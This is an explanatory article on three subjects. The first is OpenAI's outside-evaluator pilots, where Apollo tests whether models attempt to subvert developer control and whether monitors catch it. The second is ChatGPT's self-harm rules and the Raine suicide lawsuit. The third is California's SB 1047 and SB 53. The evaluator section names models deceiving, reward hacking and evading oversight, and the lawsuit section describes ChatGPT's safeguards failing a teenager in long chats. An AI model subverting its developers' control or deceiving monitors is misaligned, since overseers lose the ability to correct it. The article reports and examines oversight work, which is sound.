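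| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as OpenAI trains them? | Ongoing, with findings published along the way | Model internals |

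METR's training run, OpenAI's largest so far, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well. METR may set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again.

Apollo and Transluce have both described their working conditions in public.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with staff | Freely with pre-approved employees only | An OpenAI point of contact, with no interviews among the listed terms |
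| Internal messages | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Right to publish | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | One report under its own editorial control, covering released models only |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
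| Disputes | OpenAI's general procedure for the pilots | The point of contact, then OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

The last of these is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, and will give it an unredacted version of the findings.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from the stronger promise.

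### What Apollo needs for its four claims

Apollo's *Principles* recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. In the pilot, Apollo is to assess four:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not get models to attempt it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
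4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo needs different evidence for each claim. For the first, it has to examine what OpenAI rewarded throughout training. For the second, it has to test the resulting models. The third requires records of how the models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them, and the fourth requires the models' written reasoning and the systems that monitor it. A clean result for one claim doesn't establish the others. Even if Apollo found nothing wrong with a model's training, it would still need the records of internal use to know whether the model had misbehaved during that use.

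Narrow access also affects good and bad findings differently. Apollo can disprove the first claim by finding one bad incentive anywhere in training, but to confirm the claim, it has to check all of training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has ten stages, and that Apollo thinks there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of them contains a bad incentive. Apollo inspects one stage, chosen at random, and would certainly notice the problem if it were there. If it finds nothing, the chance that one of the other stages has the problem is

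(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = about 47 percent.

So the clean result reduces Apollo's suspicion by only three percentage points. Inspecting five stages without finding anything would reduce it to 33 percent, and inspecting all ten would reduce it to zero. If OpenAI chooses the stage, a clean result may be even weaker evidence, because the company could know which stages look good.

### The December dispute

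In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

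Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Chen's phrase "initial access" could mean that OpenAI planned to start small and expand later. But in its announcement, OpenAI had already promised more for the first stage than access to one part of one model's training. It had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, as well as monitoring systems and the behaviours they had flagged. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could not confirm even the first claim, and would have almost no basis for its planned second report, about testing, internal use and detectability.

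Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly concluded in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

The scope matters more because OpenAI uses such assessments in its arguments about regulation. Faisal reports that the company resists publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and offers third-party evaluators instead. A small pilot is a reasonable way to learn how to host evaluators, but it is a poor substitute for a regulator if the company can decide, after announcing the questions, how much evidence the evaluators see.

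### Talking to employees

Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight left out the O-ring problem, but any of several engineers could have explained it in a minute. An OpenAI employee who has a similar worry but is not on the approved list cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence.

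Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from conversations. It may include information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but they might not know whether it was a serious warning or a misunderstanding.

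OpenAI has a reasonable case for requiring attestation, because employees can be wrong about matters outside their own work, and a published report could present a casual remark as a finding. The rule would be less restrictive if Apollo could read the internal messages, since it could then check more of what employees told it.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired wrote to its oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also says that OpenAI used to encourage staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. The letter gives one side of a dispute over their dismissal,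 but if employees are as afraid as it says, a longer list of approved contacts would not help much.

### Results that stay inside the company

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Suppose OpenAI's tests detect deception well in released models but poorly in the newest internal one. Transluce could publish the good result, but only the Safety and Security Committee would receive the bad one.

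This keeps the public from learning much of what evaluators hoped to find out through inside access, since some of the most severe risks may arise before release. Readers of Transluce's public report can learn how good OpenAI's tests are for models that people already use, but not whether those tests are good enough for the models that OpenAI's staff use internally.

Transluce will also see only selected tests. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them. The report can therefore support conclusions about the tests Transluce sees, but it can support conclusions about OpenAI's testing as a whole only if those tests are representative.

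METR has more freedom, but only within one training run. It can look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI missed in that run, and anything it finds would be important because this is the largest run of its kind. If it finds nothing, that would be little evidence about other runs, earlier stages of training or what happened once employees started using the model.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make models safer, but it is not set up to give the public an independent verdict.

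### OpenAI's reasons for the limits

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

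Confidentiality and security are the other reasons. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for all four pilots, including a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a period for fixing problems before publication. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

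These concerns are legitimate. Someone with full access to a frontier company could leak methods worth billions of dollars, and a report that describes an unfixed weakness could help attackers. But these concerns justify some limits better than others. GovAI points out that working on site allows deeper access under stronger security controls, so a screened evaluator on a company device should be able to see more than a remote one. Security does not explain why Apollo should examine only one part of training, and OpenAI can already ask for confidential material to be redacted before anything is published.

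The lack of a standard is a good reason to start with a pilot, but a weaker reason for falling so far short of the pledge, because there was also no standard when Altman made it.

### Why the evaluators accepted

The November terms are better for evaluators than the old contracts. Transluce has editorial control, whereas OpenAI previously had to approve every publication for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions from Apollo simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Both evaluators can see internal records that outsiders normally could not.

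They also secured the right to disclose the limits of their own work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can explain which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and what difference that made. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators use the same standard, readers can compare the access each evaluator had.

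Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. If evaluators had refused anything less than employee-like access, they might have learned nothing this winter and lost the chance to show OpenAI that hosting them is manageable.

People may hear that independent experts assessed OpenAI and miss the pages about what the experts couldn't see. Disclosing those limits makes this less likely, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

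Meinke's complaint suggests that the right to disclose is useful, because the public learned of the problem within three weeks of the announcement, while OpenAI could still widen the scope. Chen's reaction suggests that using the right may have drawbacks, because evaluators who want more access next year have to ask the company they have just criticised.

### What Anthropic let METR see

On 5 November, shortly before OpenAI announced its pilots, METR published the results of a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and extensive other non-public data.

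Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's posts, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

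METR could still reach substantial conclusions. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

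The private Risk Report also let METR check Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

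Two matters because it is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evidence supports little stronger than "plausible", since the range in METR's other report extends well below two. Even with all the data, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

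Other people could then use METR's conclusions. Anthropic had said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version, so, like any other reader, she had to rely on her colleagues' judgement of the missing evidence.

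Anthropic's right to redact was at least as broad as OpenAI's is in the pilots, but METR saw enough to answer its main question and could publish the answer. The redactions removed much of the evidence, but readers still learned that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. If Transluce reaches an equally important conclusion about an internal-only OpenAI model, it will have to leave out both the evidence and the conclusion.

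## ChatGPT and suicide: from refusal to a set of response rules

OpenAI limits what outside evaluators can see, but it publishes the rules it wants ChatGPT to follow, so anyone can compare versions. In 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to talk about self-harm. By 2024 they required it to keep talking, respond with care, give no information about methods and point the person towards help.

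The change became part of a lawsuit after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 following months of conversations with ChatGPT. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour, or contact Samaritans in the UK.)

### The rules, version by version

TIME reports that ChatGPT's behaviour guidelines of July 2022 told it to "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'". Fortune (2023) describes the same guidelines as telling ChatGPT to decline inappropriate requests in general.

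In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave. It distinguishes rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. One rule is that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". One default is that the model should let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and should not "change or quit the conversation".

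OpenAI revised the document several times. The table compares the 2022 guidelines with the first draft and two later versions of the *Model Spec*, from February and October 2025.

| Version | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Continuing the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Refuse the subject | Refuse the subject |
| May 2024 | Banned, in the section on dangerous information | "Should not" change or quit |
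| February 2025 | Banned, in the section on risky situations | "Should never" change or quit |
| October 2025 | Banned, with more attention to indirect signs of risk | "Should never" change or quit |

These are the dates of documents, and ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed at other times. The May 2024 draft of the Model Spec, the first version, says that OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, although parts of it came from documents OpenAI had already used in training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If so, ChatGPT began to move away from flat refusal more than a year before that draft appeared.

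Readers could find out that OpenAI had dropped refusal only by comparing the first draft of the Model Spec with the older guidelines. OpenAI's announcement of the draft, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), discusses shoplifting, phishing emails and people who think the Earth is flat, but does not mention self-harm.

### Four parts that forbid the old behaviour

The parent requirement is that ChatGPT refuses to discuss self-harm. Four parts replaced it:

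1. respond with care and without judgement;
2. do not encourage self-harm or explain how to do it;
3. refer the person to crisis services or other help;
4. stay in the conversation.

A chatbot that always refuses would meet the old requirement but break the fourth part, so the split does not simply weaken the requirement. The Model Spec includes, as an example of what not to do, a reply that says "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" and changes the subject.

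If ChatGPT had always recognised the subject and refused, no long conversation about suicide could have developed. But refusal did not guarantee the person's safety, because someone who is told only "I can't answer that" gets no sympathy or helpline number.

### The case against flat refusal

OpenAI says it aims to help people feel heard and find support. The February 2025 rules warn against judgement, stigma and dismissiveness, and a curt refusal can easily come across as all three. Some people may tell a chatbot something they have not managed to tell anyone else. If it refuses to discuss the subject, it misses the chance to direct them to someone who can help.

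This is a good argument, but OpenAI has published little evidence for it. Neither the Model Spec's passages on self-harm nor the company's 2025 posts about it cite a study that compares refusal with a supportive reply. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does report that more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the replies of different models. Their ratings can show whether one model responds better than another, but not whether people in crisis do worse when a chatbot declines to talk.

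The clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time if half the replies were desirable. "Respond with care" is therefore harder to check than "refuse", which anyone can verify by reading the reply.

The argument is also a strong reason for a kind first reply that includes a crisis line, but a much weaker reason for never ending the conversation, because ChatGPT could respond kindly and still stop at some point, ideally after connecting the person with someone else.

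The Raine family's lawyers think OpenAI had another motive. One of them, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". OpenAI says its goal is not to hold people's attention. The rules alone can't show which motive OpenAI had, since an instruction never to quit the conversation would serve either one.

### What the family alleges and what the documents say

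Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had brought forward the release of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

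*News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's lawyers, says the new version changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. It alleges that OpenAI removed suicide safeguards twice, in May 2024 and February 2025.

The documents largely support the first allegation, since the older guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse and the May 2024 draft told it to stay in the conversation. But the lawyers also say that staying became the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm became secondary. The documents ranked them in the opposite order, because the ban was a rule that nobody outside OpenAI could override, while staying was only a default.

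The second allegation is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the claim that the February revision removed suicide and self-harm from what the lawyers' summary calls a category of fully disallowed content. OpenAI did move the ban to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The lawyers say this reduced it to a duty to take care and try to prevent imminent harm, so ChatGPT could discuss methods as long as death was not imminent. But the February text still includes the rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", still gives that rule more authority than users and developers have, and includes an example in which the model refuses to describe methods to someone who has mentioned no immediate plan.

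The lawyers also describe the February guidance on mental health as three steps: acknowledge the emotion, provide reassurance and continue the engagement. The guidance does tell the model to acknowledge feelings and never quit, but it also warns against "unrealistic reassurances" and against normalising harmful behaviour.

So the written ban was in force throughout those months. If ChatGPT coached Raine towards suicide, as his family alleges, it broke OpenAI's rules, and the failure lay at least partly in training and enforcement.

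According to the original complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. The 1,275 mentions are hard to interpret because a reply that names a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The 377 identified messages matter more because they suggest that OpenAI's software could detect the danger. Yet ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted anyone, according to court filings cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*.

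In their summary, the lawyers also say that the share of Raine's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent in January to 17 percent in April, and they link this rise to the February revision. The timing alone is poor evidence for that link, because a person's crisis can deepen for many reasons and publishing a new Model Spec does not by itself change the model people are using.

### OpenAI's defence

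OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued that he broke the terms of use and got around the safeguards by disguising his intentions.

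A long history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused his death, but the conversations could still have made things worse. The rules most need to protect people with such a history.

The ban on giving methods works only if ChatGPT can identify what a request is for. A person in crisis may hide this out of shame or because ChatGPT refused a direct question, so OpenAI cannot reasonably assume that such users will be open about their intentions. Its October 2025 rules depend less on this openness, because under them the model should act on indirect signs when the context strongly suggests a risk.

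If ChatGPT did direct Raine to help more than 100 times, it often followed the third part. But the rules included no further step for when referral did not help, so they required much the same response after the hundredth referral as after the first.

### Three guarantees missing from the parts

Suppose someone writes to ChatGPT about suicide for several hours every night. Each reply is kind, gives no methods, includes a crisis line and keeps the conversation open. ChatGPT has followed every rule, but most people would say something has gone badly wrong.

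One missing guarantee is a limit on the conversation as a whole. The rules mostly describe a good reply, so a hundred acceptable replies can add up to an unacceptable conversation. The database program in the introduction had a similar gap, because its approval rule applied to each deletion but not to the total. As with secrecy, checking each part separately does not show that the whole meets the requirement.

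The rules also don't allow ChatGPT to end the conversation. Losing that option is the clearest loss compared with refusal, and the Raine family wants it partly restored. The Los Angeles Times reports that their lawsuit asks for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm.

Finally, the rules do not ensure contact with a person. ChatGPT can give someone in crisis a phone number, but that person has to call it. OpenAI's answer to the complaint, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), says that Raine told ChatGPT he had "repeatedly reached out to people", which, if true, means he had already tried what ChatGPT was advising.

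In August 2025 OpenAI used human reviewers when users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the private nature of the conversations. Privacy is a serious reason not to involve the police, but a weaker reason to offer no other way to reach a person.

### Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation

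The example of the nightly conversations assumes that every reply follows the rules. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

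OpenAI had a second layer, a classifier that automatically blocked replies that went against the model's safety training. The company said the classifier had sometimes failed too, usually because it underestimated how serious the content was.

The admission shows that the instruction to stay in the conversation is more dangerous than it seemed, because it keeps people in the long conversations where the ban on harmful replies is least reliable. A team that tested the four parts only in short exchanges would have had no reason to suspect this problem.

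### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users assumed in heise's *ChatGPT*.

The estimate is rough because such conversations are rare. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag some harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent of users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system would also miss people who give no explicit sign. The real number is probably still large enough that even a rare failure would affect many people.

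OpenAI also compared its models before and after an update on 3 October. Its four main results on suicide and self-harm come from different tests:

| Test | Result | Who judged the replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77 to 91 percent | Automated graders |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations | 52 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Clinicians |
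| Recent real conversations | About 65 percent fewer replies that fell short of the standards | OpenAI's estimate |
| Difficult long conversations | Over 95 percent "reliability" | OpenAI's estimate |

In the first test, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 23 to 9 percent. OpenAI chose cases that its models handled badly, so 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a narrower measure, whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. On its test for self-harm instructions, the score rose from 80.5 to 89 percent. OpenAI again chose hard cases deliberately, and another AI model judged the replies.

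The fourth result is the most relevant to the admission of August, but OpenAI does not say whether it refers to 95 percent of replies or 95 percent of conversations. If it means replies, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten difficult replies is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = about 40 percent.

All four results show an improvement, and the clinicians' ratings make it unlikely that automated grading alone explains it. But OpenAI designed the tests and set the standards. The tests also measured only what ChatGPT wrote, so they can't show whether users got help.

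Independent evidence is much more limited. Denver7 reports that a 2025 study, which it attributes to the American Psychiatric Association, called for "further refinement" in how the major AI companies address mental health. The study came out before the October update, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's figures. A useful outside test would simulate conversations lasting weeks and count how many go wrong at any point.

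### Partial replacements for what was lost

OpenAI has added several protections since the lawsuit. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it says apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also promised parental controls within a month. The Raines' lawyers say these controls quickly proved ineffective.

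In December OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety ahead of other goals. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says that the company was also starting to use a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections until the user proves they are an adult. Under Anthropic's newer policy, by contrast, uncertainty about competitors leaves the weaker safeguards in place.

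Two changes in May 2026 address the gaps more directly. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier signs of risk, so that the model does not have to judge each message in isolation. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent, and that in ordinary chats users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes that could affect later replies.

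The other change is a feature called Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can name a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if both its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. OpenAI says parents who use the parental controls also receive safety notifications about their children.

| Missing guarantee | What OpenAI has added | What is still missing |
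| --- | --- | --- |
| A limit across the conversation | Safety summaries | A point at which ChatGPT must do something different |
| An end to the exchange | Reminders to take a break | The October 2025 rules still forbid ChatGPT to quit |
| Contact with a person | Notifications to parents and trusted contacts | Anyone who has not set these up |

Trusted Contact comes closest to filling a gap in the written rules, because it lets someone other than the user learn of the danger. It is voluntary, which respects adults' privacy, but it cannot help people who have nobody to name. These may include some of the people who rely on ChatGPT most.

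### The lawsuits in 2026

By 2026 the Raines' suit was one of many. The Next Web counted at least eight suits over deaths and other harms, including three more suicides and four cases described as AI-induced psychotic episodes. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) concerns a petition to coordinate the Raine case with others, and OpenAI says the court has since grouped a number of them in a single proceeding. Coordination lets one court manage similar cases together but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

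The Raines' claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends on what ChatGPT wrote to their son, what OpenAI told families about its safeguards, and when the company knew that those safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI publicly admitted this weakness more than four months after Adam Raine died.

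## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the law that followed

OpenAI can change the rules it writes for ChatGPT. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed some safety rules that companies like OpenAI could not change. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a smaller bill, also by Wiener.

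### What SB 1047 required

The first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

The parent requirement, a single paragraph of the bill, bars a developer from releasing a model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause critical harm or materially help someone else cause it. The paragraph also bars the developer from using such a model internally, except to train it, test it or comply with the law.

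Most of the bill's other duties support this ban:

- Before training, the developer protects the model against theft and misuse, makes sure it can promptly shut down every copy it controls, and publishes a safety plan.
- Before release, it tests the model, adds safeguards and keeps records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
- Every year from 2026, it hires an outside auditor, who can see unredacted documents.
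- It reports safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.
- It does not punish or silence employees who report dangers to the state.

The safety plan had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care if carried out. This is a legal version of the implication test for decompositions, since the parts had to be enough to meet the broader duty.

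The ban was less strict than it sounds, because the bill did not define "unreasonable". The company would have decided first what counted as unreasonable, and the attorney general could then have challenged that decision in court. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the company to stop.

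### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it and told Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to a September 2026 article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

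*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the second bill, quotes Newsom's veto message at length. Newsom objected that the first bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

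The objection about small models is hard to reconcile with the law Newsom signed in 2025, which has the same computing threshold and exempts more companies. His point about evidence was stronger, because in 2024 the worst risks were mostly forecasts, and a legislature that acts on forecasts may require the wrong safeguards. The Assembly committee also acknowledged the opposite danger, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

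### How the audits came and went

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would check. The group called third-party risk assessment essential because developers alone cannot fully understand their technology's risks.

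Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was originally about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 he expanded it to require the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. This version did not ban dangerous releases or require audits, so it relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they said.

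The Assembly committee tried to correct this on 16 July. Its analysis compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Because critics had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, the committee's amendment delayed yearly audits until 2030. The auditors would have reported whether a company had followed its safety plan, and whether any part of the plan was too vague for them to judge.

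Other amendments set fines of up to $1 million for the most serious violations and $10 million for repeat violations. They also required a company to notify the state the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds.

By September, the bill no longer included the audits, the threshold reports or the $10 million fine. Legislators weakened it after lobbying by the tech industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

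A less noticeable loss was detail about the role of outside evaluators. The July version required companies to disclose how much access evaluators had received before a model's release, and any limits on what evaluators could tell the public. The final law requires companies to disclose only the extent to which evaluators were involved. Apollo and Transluce later had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to disclose similar information about their own work.

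### The two texts compared

The table compares the vetoed bill with the law Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Changed |
| Companies covered | Any that trains such a model | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Narrowed |
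| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Changed |
| Safety plan | Must be enough to satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach to ten topics | Weakened |
| Changes to the plan | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days, with a justification | Kept and strengthened |
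| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release, and no internal use beyond training and testing | No ban | Dropped |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Changed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents | Narrowed |
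| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | Lowered |
| Internal use | Covered by the ban | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Changed |

SB 53 also dropped a proposed state board for frontier models and a duty on cloud companies to check customers who rent enough computing power to train such a model. It kept CalCompute and added a requirement for public reports on each new frontier model.

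The revenue threshold exempts a well-funded start-up from most of the law. If a company raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model before it has many customers, it does not need a safety plan, which SB 53 calls a safety framework. It must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model.

For a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. But the attorney general can seek this fine even if nobody was hurt, while SB 1047's largest fines required harm or an imminent threat.

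Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53's whistleblower section was narrowed late in the process. SB 1047 would have protected an engineer who builds training software, and has no safety duties, for telling the attorney general about a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53's new protections don't cover this engineer. But "illusion" is too strong for the whole section, because safety staff did gain protection and other employees can still report violations of the law under California's existing whistleblower rules.

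### A company's own rules as the legal standard

SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. SB 53 instead requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by publishing a lax framework and following it exactly, yet release a model that SB 1047 would have banned.

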